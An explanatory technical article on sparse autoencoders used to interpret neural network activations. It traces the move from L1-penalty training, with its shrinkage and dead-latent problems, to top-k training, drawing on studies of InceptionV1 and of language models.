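# Improvements to sparse autoencoders since the early InceptionV1 work: top-k training and its effect on feature quality

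## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its features are judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rewrite the internal activity of another network as a sum of a few fixed directions. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one property a person can understand, such as a curve bending to the left or a passage of French. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the early layers of an image classifier. Researchers have since changed the method considerably, most notably by adding the top-k rule, which keeps only the k strongest directions on each input. Whether these changes produced clearer and more dependable features, or just a closer copy of the activity, depends on what counts as a good feature.

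### Neurons, features and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each slot in the list is a neuron. A layer with 480 neurons maps every input to a point in a 480-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this space.

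Much of this vocabulary comes from research on InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built the network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They trained it on about 1.2 million images and won that year's ImageNet classification contest under the team name GoogLeNet. Their winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven copies of the network, left the right category out of its top five guesses on 6.67% of images. The network has 22 layers with weights, and most of them apply the same neurons at every position of a grid over the image, so one photograph yields many activation vectors per layer. At the layer that interpretability researchers call mixed3b, the grid is 28 by 28, which gives 784 vectors of 480 numbers each. Gorton sampled ten positions from each image.

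In 2020 a group of researchers began the Circuits project, an attempt to understand InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons that respond to curves in one orientation, and others that respond to dog heads from any angle. It also describes neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An image optimised to excite this neuron contains whiskers and shiny bodywork, so the neuron is not detecting a subtle feature that cats and cars share. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while neurons with a single meaning are called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them separately.

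Olah and colleagues found a case in InceptionV1 that suggests why a network might end up like this. One layer has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that it lets the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same spot, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

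The general form of this idea is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks accept this interference in order to store more features. In one experiment, a toy network had two dimensions in which to represent five artificial features. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, and so seldom interfered, it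 represented more of them in overlapping directions.

That demonstration used toy networks, and the inference to real ones is less certain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives a simple counterexample to the usual inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition. If two features each align with one neuron and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and nothing is in superposition. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from each cause, and in 2026 some researchers began to question how mixed individual neurons are. Sparse autoencoders are designed on the working assumption that the superposition hypothesis is true. If there are more features than neurons, older methods such as principal component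 analysis cannot list them all, because they return at most one direction per dimension.

### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

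Here $x$ is a $d$-dimensional activation vector from the studied network. The encoder first subtracts a learned baseline, $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, so the other parameters only have to account for deviations from it. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, one for each hidden unit of the autoencoder. Multiplying by it gives each unit a score, the dot product of its row with the centered input. The bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the scores (a negative bias acts as a threshold), and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is $z$, a vector of $n$ activations.

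These hidden units are the autoencoder's latents. A latent is something the autoencoder has learned, while a feature is something the studied network represents. Whether a latent matches a feature has to be tested.

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent. The decoder rebuilds the input as $\hat{x}$ by multiplying each active latent's decoder direction by its activation, summing the results, and adding back the baseline. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$, while a separate mechanism keeps most of $z$ at zero. Early versions used an L1 penalty on the total activation. Without such a mechanism, an autoencoder with at least as many latents as input dimensions could copy the input, and its latents would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

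In a simple example, two neurons represent three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in trained toy networks. The autoencoder's biases are both zero, and its encoder rows and decoder columns equal the three directions. If only the second feature is active, with strength 4, the activation vector is (−2, 3.46). The first neuron alone doesn't identify the active feature, because all three features change its value. The encoder's scores are −2, 4 and −2, which ReLU turns into 0, 4 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the second direction by 4, which reproduces the original vector exactly, even though three features share two neurons.

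It works because only one feature is active at a time. If the first two features are both active at strength 2, the scores are 1, 1 and −2, so the right latents fire at half the right strength and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel to (0, 0). Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder of any kind could distinguish this from an input with no features.

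### Measuring the copy

Width is the number of latents, $n$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Gao and colleagues divide this error by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess. Other papers report roughly one minus this figure as explained variance.

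The distance between an activation and its reconstruction may or may not matter to the studied network, so researchers also use a behavioural measure called loss recovered. They run the network with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse its predictions become, compared with setting the activation to zero. Suppose a language model has a loss (its prediction error) of 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activation set to zero, and 2.2 with the reconstruction. Zeroing the activation raises the loss by 10, while using the reconstruction raises it by 0.2, so loss recovered is 98%.

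This score overstates the autoencoder's quality, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the baseline instead replaced the layer with its average activation, and that gave a loss of 4.0, the same autoencoder would score 90%. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by the zeroing method. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Papers use different baselines, so their percentages often can't be compared.

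### Four ways a feature can be good

None of these figures describes an individual latent. The "quality" of a latent can refer to at least four different properties, and a latent can have one without the others.

A latent is interpretable if a short description predicts when it fires. The description's recall is the share of the latent's firings that it covers, and its precision is the share of the cases it picks out in which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also covers many uses of "stop" where the latent doesn't fire. An earlier automatic scoring method gave that description a high score because the method depended mostly on recall.

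A convincing list of top examples is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful, because people are easily fooled too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. To address this, Gorton drew example images from ten evenly spaced bands of activation, from barely active to the maximum.

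A latent is complete if it fires on every instance of the property it is meant to detect. A complete latent for left-bending curves, for example, fires on all of them, including the ones on teacups. A latent can be perfectly interpretable, in that everything it fires on fits the description, and still miss a third of the curves. Looking at its firings won't reveal these misses, so testing for completeness requires labelled examples of the property, which means somebody must have thought of the property beforehand.

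A latent is causal if changing it, usually by setting it to zero or turning it up, changes the studied network's output in the way one would expect from its description. A latent or neuron can detect something yet have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues cite work in which deleting a single neuron that detects French raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

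Finally, a latent is reproducible if it still appears after an irrelevant change, such as a different seed (the random starting point of training) or a different wording of the input. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn different latents, and a latent that only one of them learns may be an accident of the run. For wording, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists pairs of sentences that mean nearly the same thing. In one pair, "favorite color" becomes "most cherished color", and a latent that ranked 128th in strength on the original falls to 205th on the paraphrase. A rule that kept only the 128 strongest latents would count it as present in the first sentence and absent from the second. The latents in these examples are right at the cut-off, where one would expect such changes.

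Nobody can examine millions of latents as thoroughly as Olah and colleagues examined the curve detectors of InceptionV1. They gave seven separate arguments that these neurons detect curves, which is probably the fullest case made for any feature. They optimised images to excite the neurons and got curves, looked at photographs that excited them strongly and moderately, and tested them on synthetic curves. They also rotated images and saw one detector's response weaken as its neighbour's grew. Then they found a procedure for detecting curves in the incoming weights, checked that later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals, and wrote a replacement by hand that behaved much like the original. Even so, they allowed that the neurons might also respond to something else in rare cases.

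### No answer key, and why a good copy proves little

Nobody has a list of the features a network really has, which makes it harder to judge the ones an autoencoder finds. A network's designers choose its architecture and training data, but the features form during training without anybody writing them down. The word "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any. They had to create their own data to know what the right features were.

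One partial substitute is a set of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks that Gao and colleagues collected, covering properties they thought a language model ought to represent. They checked whether any single latent could do each task, and they acknowledge that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Board games allow a more objective test because the state of the board is a matter of fact. For a network trained on chess transcripts, Shi and colleagues report that simple classifiers fitted to its activations with labelled examples scored 0.98 at identifying properties of the board. The best sparse autoencoders, judged one latent at a time, scored 0.48, so they had found only part of the board information in the activations.

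Low reconstruction error does not show that an autoencoder's latents are meaningful, so this precise, easily computed measure cannot replace a list of the true features. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with an autoencoder of infinite width that may use only one latent per input. It could have a decoder direction for every possible activation vector, so every input would have a latent that matched it exactly. The error would be zero and the L0, or number of active latents, would be 1, the best possible score on each measure. Yet the latents would explain nothing, because the latent for a cat beside a car would have no connection with the latent for the same cat alone, and the only accurate description of any latent would be the vector it matched.

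Each increase in width brings an autoencoder closer to the infinitely wide case, so a wider one can lower its error without capturing anything new about the studied network. Gao and colleagues therefore call it unfair to compare errors across widths. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of input dimensions.

The worry also applies outside limiting cases. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who mixed 3,200 known directions into a 100-dimensional space and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on the result. Two recent designs explained about two-thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close counterpart among the latents. However, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions when they were equally common.

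Another problem with real networks is that squared error rewards capturing whatever varies most, whether or not the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues, where an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction in a language model. Disrupting that direction anywhere after the first word or so barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve both the model's output and its activations in later layers used two latents for the same cluster.

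## Training with an L1 penalty, 2023 to mid-2024

From 2023 to mid-2024, researchers usually kept most latents at zero by adding a second cost to the squared reconstruction error, so that training minimised

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

on average over the activation vectors. The added cost is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations (none of them negative) multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. What researchers really want to limit is L0, but a count of active latents is no use to gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments. Lowering an activation from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count where it was. It does lower the sum, and the sum falls at the same rate for weak and strong latents.

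The sum of the activations tends to be smaller when fewer latents are active. Suppose the activation vector is (4, 0). One latent with the decoder direction (1, 0) reproduces it with an activation of 4. Two latents with the directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also reproduce it, but each needs an activation of 4, so the penalty is twice as high. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Early versions prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1.

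### Results on language models in 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this loss to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One team member rated latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which, and looked at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess what the neuron stood for. The gap is large, though it comes from one rater and a total of 162 latents and neurons.

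The median makes individual latents look cleaner than they were. One fairly interpretable latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the latent fired. The Arabic share of those tokens rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The latent also missed the Arabic prefix for "the" in several examples, where a different latent fired instead. The autoencoder as a whole recovered 79% of the loss, measured against setting the layer to zero.

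At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the same loss on two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each latent from sample texts and then predict its activations on other texts from the description alone. On this test the latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and principal component analysis, but the advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 independent component analysis, an older method, did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder brought almost no improvement. The test may partly explain this, since latents near the output are often easiest to describe by their effect on the next word, and the describing model was not given that information.

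### Gorton's study of InceptionV1

In June 2024 Gorton took the method back to the network where the Circuits researchers had first run into polysemantic neurons. The study covers the five early layers that they had already catalogued neuron by neuron, with these settings:

| Layer | λ | Latents per neuron | Part of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | all |
| conv2d1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | all |
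| conv2d2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | all |
| mixed3a | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 3×3 branch |
| mixed3b | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 5×5 branch |

The last column reflects the design of InceptionV1. After the first three layers, each layer consists of parallel branches whose filters cover image patches of different sizes. In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained on only one branch. This saved computation, and it seemed reasonable to expect a feature to be in the branch with the most suitable filter size.

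Gorton also sampled positions in each photograph in proportion to the size of their activations, so that the autoencoders trained less on the many positions, such as plain background, that produce small activations. Each autoencoder trained on about 10 million different activation vectors, repeated roughly 500 times for a total of about 5 billion. Bricken and colleagues never repeated a vector and thought this was important for good results, so the InceptionV1 autoencoders may not show the method at its best.

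The clearest finding is that some latents respond to curves at orientations that the known curve-detecting neurons in mixed3b miss. Gorton generated artificial curves at many orientations and radii and measured how strongly each latent and neuron responded. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others filled several of the gaps in orientation. This is better evidence than example photographs because the experimenter knows the orientation of every artificial curve.

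The autoencoders also found separate features within neurons that earlier work had failed to describe. The Circuits researchers could not categorise neuron conv2d1/n/44. Gorton's autoencoder resolved it into several features, including brightness changes along various orientations, colour contrasts, and complex versions of Gabor filters (detectors for stripes at a particular angle). In mixed3b, neuron n/376 responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side. It appeared to separate into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

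Neuron mixed3b/n/359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, which suggested that it combined two curve features in superposition. The autoencoder mostly split it into three latents, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while those of the two single-curve latents rose.

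The change came from the training setting, because the network was identical in all three runs. A stronger penalty pushes every activation down, yet the single-curve latents became stronger, so part of the signal moved to them from the double-curve latent. The answer to whether InceptionV1 has a double-curve feature therefore depends on λ.

The highest λ gave the more plausible features here, but a higher λ doesn't always give truer features. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, but a single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41λ. So the penalty favours merging features that often occur together. Two curves with very different orientations probably don't coincide often, which would explain why a higher λ separated them. Bricken and colleagues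 worried about the opposite effect in their language model, where one autoencoder had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different kinds of text, such as physics or mathematics. They thought the L1 penalty might be pushing too hard towards sparsity, though they also believed that the model did represent some of these combinations.

Gorton acknowledges that the study measures little. It presents examples that seemed typical to Gorton, but does not try to show systematically that they are. It does not report reconstruction error, L0, or the share of latents that a person could interpret, and it does not test how changing a latent affects the classifier's output. The results are good evidence that interpretable latents exist where the neurons were confusing, but they do not show how common such latents are or whether the network uses them.

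An appendix added later weakens the case for training on single branches. Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each latent's positive weight fell on the 5×5 branch. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80%, so even the most specialised latent had some weight on other branches, and many were spread across several. An autoencoder trained on one branch can't separate features that overlap across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated latents, so the curve results are less affected than most. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) revisited this problem with the top-k rule.

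### Why the penalty weakens activations

The L1 penalty also makes the latents report the wrong strengths. Take a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1, and suppose its feature is present with true strength $a$ while nothing else is active. The loss depends on the latent's activation $z$ as follows:

$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative is $-2(a-z)+\lambda$, which is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

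With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gives an activation of 0.8. The total loss is then 0.36, with 0.04 from the error and 0.32 from the penalty, while an exact copy would have a loss of 0.40. Training therefore underestimates the feature's strength because doing so lowers the loss. If the true strength is below 0.2, the formula gives a negative number, which ReLU can't output, so the best available activation is zero and the feature disappears from the reconstruction.

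This underestimation is called shrinkage. It takes the same amount from every activation, so weak ones lose the largest share. With the same λ, which subtracts 0.2, an activation of 10 loses 2% and one of 0.3 loses two-thirds. Ignoring interference below 0.2 is useful, but an L1 penalty can do that only by also subtracting 0.2 from everything above it. Statisticians have long known the same effect from the lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty.

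Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, gave a version of this derivation and then looked for the effect in Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activation vectors. To correct this, they froze the encoders of trained autoencoders, gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, and trained briefly without the penalty. Adjusting only the scaling factors and the decoder's baseline cut the squared error by about 6%. Replacing the language model's activations with reconstructions raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the adjustment removed about 16% of that increase. When they let the decoder directions change as well, the figures were 9% and 24%.

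The one-latent formula explains only part of these findings. It predicts that the loss of strength doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, yet the correction each latent needed was strongly correlated with how often it fired. The formula doesn't account for interference between latents.

The scaling repair improves reconstruction without changing the features. Every latent fires on the same inputs as before, so a person who reads its examples will describe it the same way. Shrinkage matters more to someone who wants to put the reconstruction back into the network or know how strongly a feature was present.

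Removing shrinkage during training proved riskier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, described an attempt in February to replace the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off. The new penalty pushes a barely active latent towards zero just as L1 does, but hardly affects a strongly active one. The resulting autoencoders did clearly better on the usual measures, with higher loss recovered at a given L0, often by a wide margin. However, their latents were much harder to interpret, which those measures didn't capture. Many more latents fired very often, some on over 10% of inputs, and the team dropped the idea after considerable effort failed to correct this. Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*,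 address shrinkage by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of their strengths.

### Dead latents and the early repairs

A latent is dead if its score is negative on every input, so that it always outputs zero. ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change to the latent's weights doesn't change the output, and gradient descent can't improve it. The latent stays dead unless something else in the autoencoder changes.

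The L1 penalty helps cause dead latents. At the start of training, most decoder directions aren't useful. When a latent with such a direction fires, it increases the penalty but barely improves the reconstruction, so training lowers its score. In the February notes, Anthropic described this as L1 killing latents before they find a useful direction. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the problem has a more basic cause than poor initial directions. When decoder directions overlap heavily, a small change in the input can abruptly change the ideal set of active latents under an L1 penalty, and an encoder that consists of one matrix and a ReLU can't reproduce such abrupt changes.

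In the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, only 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead, though another 292 fired less than once in a million tokens. Larger autoencoders had far more dead latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire once in 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead in their own tests when they did nothing to prevent it.

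Dead latents waste computation and leave fewer directions for the remaining features, which Gao and colleagues found made reconstruction substantially worse. Dead latents don't make the live ones harder to understand. For example, the 34-million-latent autoencoder contained a very clear latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling. At four points in training, they identified the latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They drew inputs at random, favoring those the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and set each dead latent's decoder direction to match one of them. They aligned its encoder row with the same input but gave the row a small norm, so the revived latent would fire only weakly at first and interfere less with the others. Resampling produced more latents that looked interpretable, but it also caused sudden jumps in the loss,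 and training broke down if they resampled too often.

In January 2024 Anthropic introduced a gentler method called ghost gradients, after finding that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could be dead even with resampling. On each training step, the autoencoder runs a second time using only its dead latents, with an exponential function in place of ReLU so that they always receive a gradient. The method scales the output of this run down to half the length of the ordinary reconstruction's error, and adds a loss term for the difference between the two. This trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones reconstruct badly. The auxiliary loss in top-k training has the same purpose.

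Ghost gradients at first left few or no dead latents, but they took about twice as much compute. The team soon lost confidence in them. By February it had found a bug that treated every latent as dead at the start of training, but fixing it made the results worse. The team also saw little benefit from ghost gradients on larger models. In March Anthropic reported that other changes and bug fixes had superseded several of its earlier improvements.

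The recipe that Anthropic published in April used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Its most important change was to let decoder directions have any length and to multiply each latent's activation by that length in the penalty:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|_2$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Making the direction longer and the activation smaller no longer lowers the penalty, so the directions don't need a fixed length. The recipe also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives latents time to become useful before the full penalty applies. Gorton adopted the free decoder lengths and the matching rescaling of activations.

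With this recipe, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead and that widths of several million caused no problems. A month later, Templeton and colleagues reported 35% and 65% dead latents using the same recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, so the earlier result apparently didn't hold for that model at the larger widths. The April notes still listed shrinkage as a problem to solve. The team also acknowledged in them that it had worked only on lowering the training loss, and had not addressed the fact that this loss isn't what it ultimately cares about.

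A researcher who wanted about 50 active latents per input still had to train several autoencoders with different values of λ and see which one came closest. The number of active latents also depended on the model and the training setup. Anthropic trained autoencoders of the same width, for the same number of steps, on two small language models. With λ = 2, the average number of active latents was 100 for the neurons of a one-layer model and 264 for those of one layer in a four-layer model. In other runs, halving the number of latents and doubling the training time barely changed the error or the L1 total but cut the average number of active latents by 30%.

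## The top-k method of June 2024

The top-k rule removes the search over λ. The researcher chooses k, the number of active latents, and on every input the autoencoder keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), published more than ten years before the rule was used on language models.

### The k-sparse autoencoder of 2013

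Makhzani and Frey wanted hidden units that would help a classifier, not ones that would help interpret another network. They trained their autoencoders directly on images: handwritten digits from MNIST, photographs of toys from NORB, and a million 8-by-8-pixel patches cut from small colour photographs. Other methods of the time combined sparsity penalties with random noise or special activation functions, so it was hard to tell how much the sparsity itself contributed. The k-sparse autoencoder isolates the effect of sparsity because its hidden units are linear, its loss is the reconstruction error alone, and its only nonlinear step is picking the k largest units.

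The choice of k affected what the units learned. With 1,000 units and k = 100, the units trained on digits responded to very small, local pieces of the image. At k = 40 they responded to longer strokes. At k = 10 they were too global and no longer broke a digit into parts.

To measure how useful the units were, Makhzani and Frey froze them and fitted a linear classifier to their activations. Its error rate on digits was 1.35% at k = 25, compared with 1.54% at k = 40, 2.10% at k = 10 and 7.20% for a classifier on raw pixels. The best competing method, an autoencoder trained with two kinds of random noise, scored 1.60%. On the toys, the best of the three values they reported was k = 150, with 4,000 units, so the right k depended on the data. The advantage disappeared when they trained whole deep networks on the labels. A network that started from a competing autoencoder had an error rate of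 0.85% on digits, compared with 0.97% for the k-sparse version. These error rates don't measure whether a single unit has a single meaning, because the classifier could combine any number of units.

Makhzani and Frey also gave a reason why picking the largest scores might find the right units. Suppose an input really is a sum of k decoder directions, and the encoder scores each unit by the dot product of the input with that unit's direction. Each score is then the unit's true strength plus interference from the other active directions. They proved that the k largest scores belong to the correct units if

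$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2\,z_{\max}}$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the weakest and strongest true activations. With 32 equally strong features, no two directions may overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016.

This guarantee can't cover the autoencoders that people now train on language models. The activation vectors of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, have 768 dimensions, and 32,768 directions can't fit in that space with every overlap below about 0.035. The rule isn't guaranteed to find the right latents there, but it can still work well, since the proof assumes that all the interference adds up in the worst possible way.

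### The algorithm

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, brought the rule to language models after a team member, Gabriel Goh, suggested it. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4, using the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. They took it three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and rescaled every vector to length 1. The encoder is

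$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

The decoder is the same as before, and the training loss is just $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$.

Here is one pass through the algorithm with five latents and k = 2. Suppose that $x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is (3, 2, 1) and that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. (The rescaling to length 1 is left out to keep the numbers simple.)

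| Latent | Direction | Score | Activation after top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder adds 3 times the first direction to 2 times the second, which gives (3, 2, 0). The remaining error is (0, 0, 1), so the loss is 1. On the same input, a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 would ideally have activations of 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8, each 0.2 too low, whereas top-k keeps the first two latents at full strength and sets the third to zero.

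Some parts of the older design were optional. Gao and colleagues dropped the encoder bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. Training converged slightly more slowly without it but reached the same final error. Their code also applies a ReLU in case one of the k largest scores is negative, which almost never happens for reasonable values of k. Fixing the decoder directions at length 1 is no longer necessary, because there is no penalty that shrinking the activations would reduce. They kept it because it lowered the error slightly.

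At a width of 32,768, top-k autoencoders had a lower reconstruction error than L1-trained ReLU autoencoders with the same number of active latents (L0), and the advantage grew with width. Their error was about the same as that of gated autoencoders, which had appeared two months earlier, but top-k was simpler than gating and gave the chosen L0 on the first attempt.

### Which weights learn, and why latents die

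Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error. If latent $i$ is among the k that the rule keeps, the gradients of the loss for its decoder direction and its encoder row are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\mathrm{dec},i}} = -2\,z_i\,e \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\mathrm{enc},i}} = -2\,(e\cdot W_{\mathrm{dec},i})\,(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})$$

For every other latent, both are zero.

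In the example, the decoder directions of latents 1 and 2 move towards the missing (0, 0, 1), in proportion to their activations of 3 and 2. The error is at right angles to both directions, so 3 and 2 are already the best activations, and the encoder rows for these latents don't change. An L1 penalty would still have pushed both activations down.

Latent 3 gets no gradient, even though its direction matches the error perfectly. Raising its score from 1 to 1.1 wouldn't bring it into the top two, so the loss wouldn't change.

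This does no harm if latent 3 makes the top two on some other inputs. If it never does, its weights never change and it is dead. Makhzani and Frey had this problem when training on digits with k = 15. Early in training, a few units began responding to groups of similar images. Only those units improved, so they kept being picked while the rest never changed. Makhzani and Frey solved this by starting with k = 100, where nearly every unit gets picked sometimes, and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

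### Transpose initialisation and the auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues kept k fixed and used two other remedies. One is a choice of starting point. They drew the decoder directions at random and set each encoder row parallel to the matching decoder direction, so that the encoder began as the transpose of the decoder:

$$W_{\mathrm{enc}} \propto W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}$$

The encoder and decoder matrices started out tied but were free to diverge during training, whereas in the 2013 version they stayed tied throughout. Starting them tied probably helps because the latents with the highest scores are then the ones whose directions point most nearly along the input, so adding a little of them brings the reconstruction closer. If the matrices start out unrelated, the top-k rule picks latents that add irrelevant directions, and training has to suppress them. The tied start also lowered reconstruction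 error substantially. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used it as well.

The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles Anthropic's ghost gradients. It works like this:

1. During training, flag a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Run the ordinary autoencoder and compute its error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Among the dead latents, take the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ with the highest scores, and decode them alone to get $\hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z$.
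4. Add the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat{e}$ to the loss, with a small weight α.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

The usual settings were $k_{\mathrm{aux}} = 512$ and α = 1/32. Gao and colleagues chose $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ as a power of two near half the dimension of the activation vector, and found that training wasn't very sensitive to either setting. Ghost gradients had roughly doubled the compute needed for training. The auxiliary loss added about 10%, because it can reuse the encoder scores from the main loss.

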